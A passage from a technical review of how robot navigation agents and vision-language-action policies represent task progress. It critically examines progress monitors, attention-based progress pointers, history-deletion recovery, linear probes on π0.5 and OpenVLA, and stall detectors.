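A written route lists its own subtasks, so an agent that can reread the text at every step only has to keep track of its place in it, though that can still be hard. Hou and colleagues use a route that turns left after an oven and right after a lattice gate, to reach a desk in an office. An agent that has just turned has to know which of the two turns it made. Some researchers train agents to report their progress, while others look for signs of progress in agents' attention to the text.

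### Progress monitors

In 2019, Ma and colleagues built the Self-Monitoring agent for Room-to-Room (R2R), a benchmark with 7,189 routes through scanned buildings. The agent jumps between fixed viewpoints and picks one of the open directions at each. Like the ALFRED agent, it uses an LSTM as its memory and weights the words of the instruction using the previous hidden state, hₜ₋₁. It also computes a weighted summary of the surrounding images, v̂ₜ.

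The progress monitor is an extra output that estimates how close the agent is to the goal. It receives the hidden state, the image summary, the word weights αₜ and the cell state cₜ, a second list of numbers that an LSTM carries from step to step. It computes

mₜ = σ(Wₕ[hₜ₋₁; v̂ₜ]) ⊗ tanh(cₜ)

pₜ = tanh(Wₚ[αₜ; mₜ])

where ⊗ multiplies two lists entry by entry, Wₕ and Wₚ are learned weights, and tanh squeezes a number into the range from −1 to 1. The estimate pₜ can therefore be negative, as can its target yₜ, which is distance progress.

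Training minimises the sum of two errors with equal weight:

loss = −½ Σ log(probability of the correct direction) + ½ Σ (yₜ − pₜ)²

Because the monitor takes the word weights as input, training can improve its estimate by changing which words the agent attends to. Ma and colleagues intended this so that attention would move through the instruction as the agent approached the goal. During training, the agent also samples its moves according to their probabilities, so it strays from the route and a step count alone is not enough to predict the monitor's target.

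The table shows success rates in buildings that the agent had not seen in training.

| How the agent chooses its route | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable direction at each step | 42% | 44% |
| Same, but stepping back when the estimate falls | n/a | 46% |
| Beam search | 49% | 57% |

Training with the monitor barely improved the agent's own choices, and in familiar buildings success fell from 65% to 63%. The monitor was much more useful in beam search, which explores several routes at once and keeps the most promising ones. To compare routes, the agent multiplies the probability of each direction by the progress estimate. Beam search would be impractical for a real robot. On the benchmark's test server, which counts every viewpoint the agent visits while searching, it cut the path-efficiency score of a version trained on extra data from 0.56 to 0.02.

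Ma and colleagues also plotted the word weights, averaged over all runs. In the Self-Monitoring agent, attention moved steadily from the beginning of the instruction to the end, while in an earlier agent it became diffuse after the first part. But besides having a monitor, the Self-Monitoring agent combined words and images differently, and this change alone raised success from 27% to 42%. Plotting the attention of the agent that had this change but no monitor would show what the monitor contributed.

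Shridhar and colleagues adapted the idea for the two progress outputs of their ALFRED agent. The table shows the share of test tasks the agent completed.

| Extra outputs in training | Familiar rooms | New rooms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Normalised time | 3.0% | 0.3% |
| Share of subgoals | 3.8% | 0.5% |
| Both | 4.0% | 0.4% |

The improvement from 2.1% to 4.0% in familiar rooms amounts to about 29 of the 1,533 test instructions. Shridhar and colleagues call the two signals "marginally helpful". They suggest the signals may help the agent avoid repeating actions and decide when to stop, which would be consistent with its more efficient routes. Performance did not improve in new rooms.

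In another test, an expert carried out the earlier part of each task and the agent had to complete only the next subgoal. With both outputs, the average score, adjusted for path length, rose only from 67% to 68% in familiar rooms and from 45% to 46% in new ones. In new rooms, the score rose from 21% to 57% for cleaning objects but fell from 54% to 32% for switching things on or off. If the outputs had given the agent a better general sense of progress, the score for switching should not have fallen so much.

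### Why a trained output is weak evidence

A progress monitor shows that an agent can learn to report progress when trained on progress labels, but not that other agents develop a record of progress from learning to navigate. The extra loss directly trains the network to store whatever predicts the label, so a probe that later finds the label in the hidden state is detecting information the agent was trained to store.

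To test whether navigation training alone is enough for an agent to represent task progress, a researcher would have to probe an agent trained without the monitor, such as the version that reached 42%, and apply the usual controls for shortcuts.

Changes in the success rate don't show whether the agent already kept a record of its progress either. The gain of two points could be small because the agent already kept a good record, so extra training added little. It could equally be small because the agent had no such record and knowing the distance to the goal does little to help it choose the next direction.

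### Systems built around progress

More recent systems are tested on R2R-CE, a version of R2R in which the agent moves in small steps instead of jumping between viewpoints. Many are also tested on RxR-CE, which has longer routes and more detailed instructions. In both, a run succeeds if the agent stops within 3 metres of the goal. All results below come from buildings the agents had not seen in training.

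*Progress-Think* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) describes progress in words instead of as a number. A vision-language model receives the past and present images, but not the instruction, and describes the part of a route that they seem to show. If the instruction begins with leaving the bedroom and turning right, the text should match that opening once the agent has done both. A second model uses this text, the instruction and the images to choose the next three movements.

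The training needs no labels for which parts of the route are complete. It compares the model's text with every possible opening stretch of the instruction, from the first word to the whole text, and rewards a close match with any of them. The better a stretch of k words matches, the more weight it gets, and the weighted average of k serves as the estimate of progress, k̂. For any two moments t₁ < t₂ in the same episode, a penalty of

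max(0, k̂(t₁) − k̂(t₂))

discourages the estimate from falling.

Progress-Think succeeded on 60.1% of routes in R2R-CE, compared with 55.8% for the best earlier system in the paper that used a single ordinary camera. In a smaller-scale comparison, Wang and colleagues varied what the model had to predict. The agent succeeded on 43.8% of routes when it predicted the completed part of the instruction, 37.7% when it predicted the whole instruction and 33.4% when it predicted a percentage. An agent with no progress training succeeded on 33.0%, so predicting a percentage added almost nothing.

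This is reasonable evidence that a description of completed steps helps an agent more than a number does, but much weaker evidence that the description is correct. A model that added two words to its text at every step would always avoid the penalty for falling estimates, even if the robot were standing still. The final stage of training also rewards the model for keeping its text no longer than the instruction. Wang and colleagues present this reward as a guard against premature progress, but a model would earn it in full even if its text described the whole route after a single step.

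In *Seek Before You Move*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) start from a different problem, which they call progress myopia, where an agent may walk on confidently when the landmark it needs is just outside its view. They took 100 failed runs, found the first stretch where each left the correct route, and compared it with the matching stretch of an expert's run. The confidence of three existing agents, measured as the difference in probability between the two most likely actions, was similar on the failed and correct stretches.

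The agents' confidence therefore gave little warning that they were going wrong. But this was confidence in their actions, and an agent could be certain that it should walk forward without having any estimate of its progress.

SeekVLN decides at each step whether to act at once or to look left, ahead and right first. If it looks, it writes down which parts of the instruction are done, which comes next and what evidence it sees before it chooses a movement. Another vision-language model produced the written training examples. Later in training, the simulator ran two copies of the agent from the same state, one that looked around and one that did not, and rewarded looking if it brought the agent closer to the goal.

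SeekVLN raised its starting model's success rate from 54.8% to 67.5% on R2R-CE and from 52.2% to 59.7% on RxR-CE. On 100 routes, the trained agent succeeded 73% of the time when it could choose when to look, 62% when it had to look at every second decision, and 52% when it could never look. The agent writes its progress only after looking, so the last condition removed both the extra views and the written progress, and the 21-point gap between the first and last conditions cannot be attributed to either alone. A separate comparison after the first stage of training isolated the effect of the written progress, which raised success from 58.7% to 60.7%.

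The separate verifier in *Learning and Verifying Progress* is part of a system called LeaP-VLN. A large vision-language model divides the route into subtasks and passes them one at a time to a smaller model that controls the robot. When the smaller model signals that it has finished, the verifier looks at the images from that attempt and chooses between three verdicts:

- If the subtask is complete, the robot's position becomes a safe point and the next subtask begins.
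- If the subtask is unfinished but the robot is on the route, the robot continues with the rest of it.
- If the robot has left the route, it returns to the last safe point, looks around and tries again.

LeaP-VLN reached a success rate of 67.5% on R2R-CE and 69.6% on RxR-CE. Adding verification and recovery raised success by only 0.8 points on R2R-CE, or about 15 of its 1,839 routes, and by 1.7 points on RxR-CE. Training the smaller model to judge its own progress raised success more, by 5.0 points on R2R-CE and 2.7 on RxR-CE. But this training also used about 200,000 extra examples, so some of the gain may come from additional training in general.

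The table shows how much each progress component contributes on R2R-CE. The studies used different training data and sets of routes, so only the difference within each row is meaningful.

| Component | Without | With |
|---|---|---|
| Progress-Think: learning to write the completed part | 33.0% | 41.4% |
| SeekVLN: writing progress after looking around | 58.7% | 60.7% |
| LeaP-VLN: learning to judge progress | 61.7% | 66.7% |
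| LeaP-VLN: verifying subtasks and recovering | 66.7% | 67.5% |

Training agents to describe or judge their progress seems to help them reach their destinations. But these descriptions and judgments are again trained outputs, and success rates don't measure how often they are correct.

### The attention pointer

Hou and colleagues examined progress without adding an output. They studied NaVIDA, a route follower based on a vision-language model, and measured which part of the instruction it attended to just before choosing each action. They divided the instruction into K parts, S₁ to S_K. If αₜ(Sⱼ) is the attention on part j at step t, its share of all the attention on the instruction is

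pₜ,ⱼ = αₜ(Sⱼ) / Σₗ αₜ(Sₗ)

The progress pointer is the centre of mass of these shares:

μₜ = Σⱼ pₜ,ⱼ · (j − 1)/(K − 1)

It is 0 when all the attention is on the first part and 1 when it is all on the last. Suppose an instruction has four parts, which receive 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the attention. The pointer is then

0 × 0.1 + ⅓ × 0.2 + ⅔ × 0.3 + 1 × 0.4 = 0.67

The pointer would also be 0.67 if all the attention were on the third part, or if a third were on the first part and the rest on the last, so values in the middle are ambiguous. With four parts, a value near 1 does show that most of the attention is on the last part. For example, a pointer of 0.95 requires at least 85% of the attention to be there.

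Averaging over attention heads also makes the pointer ambiguous. Each layer of a transformer has several heads, which compute separate attention weights and may serve different functions. Hou and colleagues average these weights across heads at one layer of NaVIDA, the twelfth from the end. If one head attended to the first of five parts and another attended equally strongly to the fifth, the pointer would be 0.5, the position of the third part, even though neither head attended to that part.

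A researcher could address this by computing a pointer for every head and layer, choosing the best one in some buildings and testing it in others. Even a head that follows the route perfectly may not influence the agent's choice, so an intervention is also needed. When the agent is about to stop, the researcher could block its attention to the last part of the instruction and leave the images unchanged. If the agent then carried out an earlier part instead, its action would depend on that attention. As a control, the researcher could block an equally long stretch elsewhere in the text.

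### Late attention in failed runs

Hou and colleagues analysed 100 failed runs of NaVIDA from 44 tasks in 10 scenes. The pointer moved towards 1 in both successful and failed runs, but the agent got little closer to the goal in the failed ones. When the pointer was at 0.95 or above, distance progress averaged 0.797 in successful runs and 0.184 in failed runs.

They call this progress hallucination and, as in their ambiguous couch example, attribute it to the agent mistaking off-route rooms for the ones in the instruction. The agent does not go back because it no longer attends to the part of the instruction it missed.

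Some of the difference in distance progress comes from how the runs were chosen. A failed run ends more than 3 metres from the goal, so if it started 10 metres away, its distance progress at the end must be below 0.7. But 0.184 is far below that, so the mismatch between attention and distance is real. By contrast, Ma and colleagues observed that the Self-Monitoring agent's trained progress estimate ended much lower in failed runs. An agent's attention can apparently reach the end of the text when a trained progress estimate would stay low, although nobody has compared the two in the same agent.

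It is less clear that late attention means the agent registers the earlier parts as done. The last part of a route usually describes where to stop, so an agent that is about to stop for any reason may attend to it. A lost agent might also read ahead for a description of the destination. In both cases the pointer would be close to 1 even if the agent's activations correctly recorded that it had never crossed the dining room.

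Distance progress doesn't show which parts of the instruction are done either. An agent that completed five of six parts and then strayed back towards its starting point would have low distance progress, even though it was right to move on to the sixth part.

Separate completion labels would show whether an agent whose pointer is near 1 in a failed run has an incorrect record of its progress or has only moved its attention on. Landmark-RxR, a dataset that LeaP-VLN uses in training, matches parts of instructions to stretches of the route, so a simulator could label when an agent has completed each part. A researcher could train one probe per part on runs that include skipped and failed parts. In those failed runs, the probe for a skipped part should give "done" if the agent's record is incorrect and "not done" if only its attention has moved on. Matched pairs, such as two agents at the same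 desk, only one of which had passed the gate, would make the test stricter.

### Greying out and deleting past images

Hou and colleagues changed the images in NaVIDA's history to find out why the pointer advances. They defined the start of a deviation as the first of three consecutive steps more than 1 metre from the correct route. At later steps, they replaced stored images from the previous ten decisions with plain grey ones. They used only cases where all the replaced images came from off the route. The pointer moved back in over 91% of these cases.

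This test keeps the number of stored images the same, so the effect can't come from a shorter history. The pointer therefore depends on what the recent images contain. But the test does not show that the agent mistook those images for the rooms in the instruction. When the pointer is already close to 1, it has almost no room to move forward, so nearly any disturbance will move it back. The 91% figure also reflects only the direction of the change, not its size.

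Greying out images from the correct part of a route would be a useful control. If the pointer moved back just as often, the effect would not be specific to off-route images. A more direct test would replace off-route images with other real images from the same building, some similar to the rooms in the instruction and some not. If the agent is mistaking one room for another, the similar images should push the pointer forward more than the dissimilar ones.

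Hou and colleagues next returned to the moment when each failed run stopped, deleted the earliest part of its image history, and let the agent choose again. Deleting 40% of the history moved the pointer back by 0.026 on average and changed the action from STOP to a movement in 60% of cases. Deleting all of it, leaving only the current view, moved the pointer back by 0.655 and changed every STOP to a movement.

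They interpret this as evidence that rewinding the pointer lets the agent try again. Larger deletions do have larger effects on both the pointer and the action, but the smallest deletion fits this explanation poorly. If the whole average shift of 0.026 came from the 60% of runs whose action changed, the pointer in those runs moved by about 0.043, while adjacent parts of a five-part instruction are 0.25 apart. So in most runs the agent no longer chose to stop even though the pointer hardly moved, unless the pointer moved forward in many of the other runs. Something other than the pointer probably changed the agent's decision.

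Deleting history removes many kinds of evidence, any of which could explain the result. The agent loses its record of the landmarks it has seen and the turns it has made, along with clues to its position. It may also lose a measure of elapsed time, since an agent with few past images is normally near the start of its route. With no past images, its input resembles the first step of an episode, when it should attend to the first part of the instruction and should not stop.

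Deleting the earliest images first also doesn't fit the proposed explanation well. It starts with images from before the wrong turn, when the agent was still on the correct route. If off-route images push the pointer too far, the natural remedy is to delete those images instead.

Several changes to the experiment would separate these possibilities. The researcher could delete equal numbers of images from before and after the wrong turn, and replace the deleted images with copies of others to keep the history the same length. A better test would swap the histories of two runs that reached the same view after the same number of steps, where only one agent had completed the earlier parts of the instructions. If the pointer tracks completion, the swap should move it back in that agent's run and forward in the other.

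### Recovering from a wrong stop

Deleting history can turn a failed run into a successful one, even if the explanation is uncertain. Hou and colleagues let the agent continue from the same 100 stopping points after deleting different shares of its history.

| Share of history deleted | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|
| 20% | 5 |
| 40% | 11 |
| 60% | 17 |
| 80% | 23 |
| 100% | 28 |
| At least one of these | 40 |

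The best share of the history to delete differed between runs. On the route to the office desk, the agent stopped again immediately after losing 20% of its history. After losing 80%, its attention moved to the lattice gate, and it went on to reach the desk. With no history left, its attention returned to the oven, and it explored needlessly before stopping in the wrong place. The total of 40 comes from making five attempts per run and selecting those known to have worked, so it is an upper limit for these five options, not a success rate the agent could achieve alone.

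Hou and colleagues turned this into a recovery system called PHAR. When the agent tries to stop, a failure detector estimates whether the run has failed. If its score is too high, the system blocks the stop and deletes part of the history. The system learns from earlier recoveries how much to delete, using the detector's score at the next stop as feedback. The table shows how each element affected NaVIDA's success.

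| Version | R2R-CE | RxR-CE |
|---|---|---|
| NaVIDA alone | 61.4% | 57.4% |
| Refusing suspicious stops | 63.3% | 59.7% |
| Refusing stops and deleting a random share | 64.7% | 60.3% |
| Refusing stops and deleting a learned share | 67.0% | 63.2% |

PHAR also improved two other agents by 3.0 to 10.0 points without changing their weights. These gains are useful in practice, but they don't show that PHAR works by correcting a false record of progress, because deleting history might help just by making the agent do something different. Testing a version that refuses the stop and makes the robot turn around or walk back a few metres, but keeps its history intact, would show how much of the benefit depends on deletion.

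The failure detector is a recurrent probe that reads NaVIDA's activations at every decision. Hou and colleagues trained it on 2,000 successful and 2,000 failed runs, and set its threshold to reject about 3% of correct stops. On R2R-CE, it had an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.78 for a probe that used only the final step. The agent's confidence in stopping scored 0.52, barely above chance. *Seek Before You Move* also found that confidence is a poor predictor of failure. At the chosen threshold, the detector caught 47% of failed runs, and 84% of its alarms were correct.

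The study describes the detector as picking up a mismatch between the instruction and what the agent has seen, but its training labels record only whether the run succeeded. A probe could learn to predict failure from a long route, an unusual building or a large number of steps, without any information about which parts of the instruction are complete. The study doesn't rule this out, because it compares the detector with the agent's confidence and with other probes on the agent's activations. Comparing it with predictors based on step count, instruction length and the images would show how much these cues explain.

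Success also depends only on where the agent stops, so an agent that skips the kitchen can succeed, and one that completes every part of the instruction except the last may fail. Testing the detector on such runs would show whether it tracks success or the completion of parts. To train a detector of progress, the labels should mark which parts are complete at each step.

Hou and colleagues staged a case on a real robot that could serve as a model for this test. The robot had to turn right at a bookshelf and stop at a green chair, but an identical chair stood straight ahead. It skipped the turn and stopped at the wrong chair, where the detector gave a failure score of 0.95. After PHAR deleted part of the robot's history, the robot went back, made the turn and stopped at the correct chair, with a score of 0.56, low enough for the system to accept. This single staged run is only an illustration,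 and the two stops also differed in location and elapsed time. If the test were repeated with the chairs in similar surroundings and the routes to them equally long, the missed turn would be the main difference between a correct stop and a wrong one.

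## Normalised time in a robot-arm policy

At each decision, the robot-arm policy π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, receives only the current camera images, readings of the arm's own position and the instruction. Route followers such as NaVIDA also store past images, which they could in principle use to track what they have done. Bhardwaj and colleagues nevertheless found that a linear probe on π0.5's activations could predict very accurately how much of an episode was left.

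They used VLABench, a simulated benchmark with ten tasks, such as putting a named fruit on a plate, pouring a condiment over a dish or pulling a book from a shelf. Each task has 500 successful demonstrations, and VLABench provides a version of π0.5 fine-tuned on them. The researchers fed the demonstrations to this frozen policy and recorded its activations. Their label for step t of an episode with T steps was

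τ = 1 − t/T

This is normalised time counted backwards, from 1 at the start to 0 at the end, so a falling value means the task is advancing.

The study tests τ at the three levels defined earlier: weak decodability on new data of the same kind, strong decodability on changed inputs, and steerability through edits to the activations.

### A reading of the scene

π0.5 joins PaliGemma, a pretrained vision-language model from Google, to a smaller network that generates movements. PaliGemma consists of an image encoder and an 18-layer language network called Gemma. The researchers trained one linear probe per layer and could decode τ from the early layers of the image encoder and the first few layers of Gemma. At Gemma's first layer, numbered 0, the probe had an R² of 0.95. If the labels are spread evenly between 0 and 1, its typical error is √(0.05/12), or about 6% of an episode.

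The policy has no step counter or memory for the probe to read, but the robot's view changes as the task progresses. When a robot puts a pear on a plate, its gripper is empty at the start, closed around the pear in the middle and above the plate near the end. If the demonstrations run at a fairly even pace, each of these views occurs at a typical time, and a probe can learn to map views to times. This method would fail for the robot that has to lift a cube three times, because the views repeat.

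Bhardwaj and colleagues tried to rule out that the signal was already in the inputs. They trained one probe on π0.5's activations and another on the raw observations, using 50 episodes of the condiment task, and tested both on 100 others. The activation probe had an R² of 0.807 and a mean error of 0.103, while the observation probe had an R² of −2627.7 and a mean error of 11.97 on a label between 0 and 1. The observation probe failed to fit, so its result doesn't show that the current view lacks the information. A probe on the vision network's output would be a fairer baseline, and it would probably do well, judging by the study's results for the image encoder.

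Small neural networks also did far better on the true labels than on shuffled ones, but that control does not rule out this kind of shortcut.

The probe's success on new tasks depended heavily on which tasks it was trained on. The researchers trained probes on every combination of one to nine tasks and tested each on the remaining ones. The best combination of eight tasks reached an R² of about 0.85 on the other two. The average R² over combinations rose from about 0.05 with one training task to 0.37 with three, then levelled off, and some combinations scored below zero. Because the best combination was chosen by its test score, the average is a better estimate of how a probe would perform on a new task.

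### Before and after robot training

To find out where the signal comes from, the researchers compared four models: PaliGemma alone, π0.5 after general robot training but before fine-tuning, and fine-tuned versions of π0.5 and its predecessor, π0. Probes could read τ from all four, but they did much better on the three robot-trained models, and about equally well on each of those.

The paper's abstract stresses that the signal is present in PaliGemma before any robot training, while its results section concludes that large-scale robot training establishes it. Both conclusions are compatible with a scene-reading account, because PaliGemma can already represent a gripper, a pear and a plate, and robot training would make it better at representing where they are relative to one another. The version of π0.5 without fine-tuning did about as well as the fine-tuned one, so the probe's success does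 not depend on π0.5 having memorised these particular demonstrations. The study did not include a copy with random weights, so it does not show how much of PaliGemma's score required training.

### Naming another object

If the signal is progress on the instructed task, it should change when the instruction does. Bhardwaj and colleagues replaced the target in each instruction, for example asking for the apple instead of the pear, and left the images and arm readings unchanged. The layer-0 probe's output hardly changed. They conclude that this probe probably relies on vision alone and that τ is not strongly decodable with it. The title of *Natural State-Prediction Accuracy can Hide Weak Controlled Responsiveness in VLA Readouts* (2026) describes the same general problem.

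There may be a simpler reason for the result at this layer. In the paper's notation, layer 0 holds the input to Gemma's first block, before attention has combined words with images. The probe reads an average over all tokens, so its output, φ, is a sum of separate contributions:

φ = (contribution of images and arm readings) + (contribution of words) + b

Changing "pear" to "apple" can then only shift the output by the same amount at every step, whatever the robot is holding. A linear probe of this kind therefore cannot detect whether the gripper holds the fruit named in the instruction.

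The researchers then trained a new probe at layer 10 on both the original and the swapped instructions. They labelled every swapped case τ = 1, meaning no progress, because they had no demonstrations of the swapped tasks from which to compute a true value. For each step, training also applied the penalty

[m(t) + φ(zₜ) − φ(z′ₜ)]₊²

where φ(zₜ) is the probe's output for the activations under the original instruction, φ(z′ₜ) is its output under the swapped one, and [ ]₊ replaces negative values with zero. The penalty disappears only if the output for the swapped instruction is higher by at least m(t), which grows from 0.5 at the start of the episode to 2.5 at the end.

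The new probe's output fell over the episode under the original instruction and stayed near 1 under a swapped one, so it did respond to the instruction. But it explained only a third of the variation in τ under the original instruction (R² = 0.33). When the researchers repeated the training at every layer, they found no response to the instruction in layers 0 to 4. The response appeared around layers 5 and 6 and stayed at a similar level until it declined at the last layer. This is good evidence that the middle layers combine the instruction with the scene.

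This is weaker evidence for progress. Strong decodability doesn't allow retraining, but this probe was trained on the same kind of changed inputs used to test it. The training penalty also pushed the probe towards the observed pattern, a gap that widens with time. A probe could produce this gap by detecting that the robot is handling a fruit the instruction doesn't name.

The label is also wrong in some cases. If a pear and an apple lie side by side and the arm has moved most of the way towards them, it is almost as close to grasping one as the other. Yet the label counts the approach as progress for one instruction and as no progress for the other. Real demonstrations of both tasks in the same scene would give correct labels. Training an ordinary probe at layer 10 without swapped instructions would show whether the response to the instruction appears even without them.

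The policy's behaviour makes the result even harder to interpret. In the fruit task, when the researchers swapped the word in the instruction, π0.5 reached for the original fruit in all ten episodes. When they kept the instruction but swapped the positions of the target and another object, the policy grasped the target in its new place in 3 of 18 episodes and went to the old location in the other 15. They conclude that it had memorised the usual layout of the scene.

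When the instruction changes from pear to apple, the robot keeps fetching the pear. The layer-0 probe's output barely changes, and it correctly tracks how far the robot is through fetching the pear. The layer-10 probe's output tracks the instructed task, on which the robot makes no progress. If the layer-10 output reflects information about the instruction in π0.5's activations, the policy does not seem to use that information to choose which fruit to fetch.

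Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge that their label mixes elapsed time with completion and that a fully semantic definition would need completion labels. They regard the response to swapped instructions as partial evidence against a purely time-based interpretation. But a policy that receives only current inputs could not have counted elapsed time anyway, and the response does not distinguish completed subtasks from views that typically occur late in the task.

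### An edit that did not carry through

In the steering test, the researchers shifted the layer-0 activations along the probe's direction, using the formula described earlier, to simulate an advance of 0.2 in τ, or a fifth of an episode. The readings of τ from separate probes at each later layer did not change. The researchers also compared the resulting actions with the demonstrator's at the corresponding later moment, using five demonstrations with five shifts each. The actions remained far from the demonstrator's, while the comparison without a shift gave a distance near zero.

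The edit did not show up in any later layer, so the failure is not evidence that π0.5 ignores τ. The size of the edit is also unclear, because the main text uses 0.2 for the distance moved forward and the appendix uses the same symbol for the target reading. Even a successful edit might not have produced the later action. If the image still shows the pear on the table, a policy that takes the image into account should not close the gripper over the plate. The researchers call the test narrow because they tried only one direction at one layer with one strength.

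Other directions do steer π0.5. Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, trained linear probes to predict features of behaviour, such as which object the robot would pick up. During each run, they adjusted the activations whenever a probe's prediction fell outside a chosen range. The table shows how often the robot behaved as they wanted, over 100 simulated runs for the bottle and 50 real-robot runs for each of the others.

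| Wanted behaviour | Unmodified π0.5 | Reworded instruction | Edited activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp a wine bottle by its base | 28% | 40% | 73% |
| Grasp a full coffee mug by its handle | 14% | 46% | 74% |
| Choose a banana, not a fork, for a blender | 52% | 40% | 100% |
| Choose a glass bowl, not a plastic one, for an oven | 48% | 62% | 100% |

An earlier steering method reduced the figure for the bottle to 3%, so not every disturbance would cause these changes. The failure with τ therefore does not occur because linear edits generally fail on π0.5.

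Several differences between the two studies could explain the contrast. Buurmeijer and colleagues kept correcting the activations throughout a run. Their features also describe what the robot will do, so a direction that predicts them is probably closely tied to how the model computes the action, whereas a direction that predicts typical time from the view may not be. The early layer alone is a less convincing explanation, because in π0 their pushes at earlier layers tended to change the arm's commands more than pushes at later ones. The obvious next experiment is to steer τ at layer 10 with several strengths and repeated corrections.

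### A detector for stalled progress

Bhardwaj and colleagues also put the probe to practical use in a detector that compares its reading with the value expected at that point in the run:

V(t) = φ(zₜ) − (1 − t/E[T])

Here E[T] is the task's expected duration, estimated from normal runs. The detector raises an alarm when V first exceeds a threshold. Suppose a task normally takes 100 steps and the robot gets stuck at step 30. The reading stays at 0.7 while the expected value keeps falling. With a threshold of 0.2, the alarm comes just after step 50, when the expected value drops below 0.5.

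To create abnormal runs, the researchers corrupted the camera images with noise, colour shifts, blur or black squares, starting a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the run. They compared their detector with two that learn what normal activations look like (Mahalanobis distance and a variational autoencoder) and with two versions of SAFE, a detector trained on both normal and abnormal runs. The table gives AUROCs for tasks and for kinds of corruption that were absent from the SAFE detectors' training data.

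| Detector | New tasks, each decision | New tasks, whole run | New corruptions, each decision | New corruptions, whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress detector | 0.833 | 0.851 | 0.871 | 0.960 |
| SAFE, feedforward | 0.935 | 0.917 | 0.844 | 0.894 |
| SAFE, recurrent | 0.849 | 0.838 | 0.641 | 0.857 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.859 | 0.719 | n/a | n/a |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.796 | 0.778 | n/a | n/a |

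The progress detector's results are strong, given that it was trained without abnormal runs. It beat both SAFE detectors on new corruptions and came second to the better one when scoring whole runs on new tasks. When scoring single decisions, it did worse than that SAFE detector on colour shifts (0.750 against 0.811) and black squares (0.802 against 0.858).

But part of its success on whole runs may come from the elapsed-time term in its formula. A run's score is the highest V it reaches. If a disturbed robot is still trying at step 150 of a task that should take 100, the expected value has fallen to −0.5, so V is at least 0.5 even if the probe reads exactly 0. A plain timer that flags overlong runs would share this advantage, and the comparison does not include one.

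The corruption also affects the images the probe reads. A flat reading could mean that the robot has stopped making progress, or that the probe no longer works on blurred images. The researcher could separate these explanations by giving the policy clean images and the probe corrupted ones. If the alarm still sounded while the robot finished its task, the detector would be responding to the blur.

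The detector needs the expected duration of every task, including those outside the probe's training data, but for a truly new task this is not yet known. The formula also treats a slow robot like a stuck one. In the example above, a robot working steadily at half speed would reach the threshold at step 40, when its task was 20% complete and nothing was wrong.

Any such alarm comes after the trouble has begun. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) criticises measuring a failure detector's warning time back from the end of the episode, because the task may already be unrecoverable when the alarm sounds. For example, a 20-step delay is too long if the robot has knocked over a glass. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) also uses linear probes on π0.5 for monitoring during a run.

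### World states and coming changes in OpenVLA

Earlier work on OpenVLA, another policy that acts on the current image, used the kind of completion labels that the π0.5 study lacked. In *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) recorded OpenVLA moving a black bowl to a plate in ten simulated tasks. At each step, the simulator supplied yes/no labels for facts such as whether the bowl was in the gripper, whether it was on the plate, and which object the arm should move towards next. Linear probes on most of the 33 layers were more than 90% accurate on new episodes.

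That figure is hard to judge without a baseline. Lu and colleagues removed only labels that were the same in more than 99% of steps and did not balance the rest, so always giving the most common answer could also score above 90% on many facts. They had only five successful episodes per task. The robot always took one of two bowls to the plate, which they concede made probing much easier. The order never varied either, so "move towards the plate" and "the bowl is in the gripper" carry nearly the same information. As with τ, an image of the current scene would be enough to produce the labels.

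Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, instead trained probes to predict how the scene would change. They summarised each scene as a vector e, and the probes predicted eₜ₊ₖ − eₜ, the change over the next k steps. On test data, the best probes had an R² of 0.09 to 0.18 for one step and 0.52 to 0.67 for 30 steps, depending on the set of tasks. Probes that received only the current scene vector did worse, so OpenVLA's processing made the coming change easier to predict.

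The researchers interpret this as an internal model of how the world changes. Information about the current stage could explain part of the result, since runs of the same task follow a similar course and the stage largely determines what happens over the next 30 steps. The activations also help determine the arm's next movement, which directly accounts for some of the change. Testing the probes on the outcomes of actions the policy did not choose would help separate a model of the world from a prediction of the policy's own behaviour.

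### Past frames that add little

A policy that receives an earlier image may not store anything from it. In *Present but Not Remembered*, Liao and Cao (2026) studied Octo, which receives the previous and current frames. A linear probe on the activations at the previous frame's tokens could predict that frame's content with an R² of 0.389. But consecutive frames are nearly identical, so Liao and Cao removed the part of that content that was predictable from the current frame and probed for the remainder. The highest R² across 81 versions of the probe was 0.019. A larger Octo and CronusVLA gave 0.015 and −0.011.

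They then replaced the activations for the previous frame with those from another episode and measured how much the action changed. In the smaller Octo model, the replacement had a larger effect when the current frame was completely black than when it was clear. This difference disappeared by the sixth of the model's numbered layers, and milder damage to the current frame made no significant difference. In CronusVLA, the replacement instead had a larger effect when the current frame was clear.

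In Liao and Cao's measurements, the past frame influenced Octo's action even when the current frame was clear, at least when the past frame came from an unrelated episode and contradicted what the policy could see. On a scale where 1 is full use of the history, replacing the history at layer 0 had an effect of 0.356 with a clear current frame and 0.481 with a black one. Their description of Octo as using its history only when it loses the present view is therefore too absolute.

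They also state that they cannot rule out a more abstract record, such as task progress, that a linear prediction of the previous frame would miss. Octo is unlikely to have such a record because its input covers only two frames. Those frames can show that a subtask has just finished, but a few steps later the evidence is gone unless it is still visible in the current frame.

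## When a policy mistakes elapsed time for progress

A policy that stores images from the whole episode has more room than Octo to record finished subtasks, but its memory also reveals how long the episode has lasted. Zhang and An made simulated robot arms wait to test whether the arms act on elapsed time instead of progress.

### Why a clock is easy to learn

The study centres on two tasks from RoboMME, a benchmark for robot memory. In PickXtimes, the robot must pick up a cube and place it on a target K times (K is between 1 and 5), then press a button. In SwingXtimes, it carries a cube back and forth between two targets up to three times.

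Zhang and An measured how well time predicts progress in steadily paced demonstrations, using a time-only predictor like the one for the corridor. It gave the right number of finished repetitions 89% of the time on PickXtimes and 80% on SwingXtimes, compared with 47% and 42% for always guessing the most common number overall. In two sets of real demonstrations, where people steered a robot through three repetitions, it was right 92% and 93% of the time. It did worse on less regular data, falling to 62% across all three tasks of one dataset.

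A policy can learn to distinguish waiting from working on the task only if its training data includes some waiting. In the two real datasets, at most 1.8% of demonstrations contained a motionless period of two seconds or more. Imitation training therefore almost never penalises a policy for inferring progress from elapsed time.

### Pauses that end the task early

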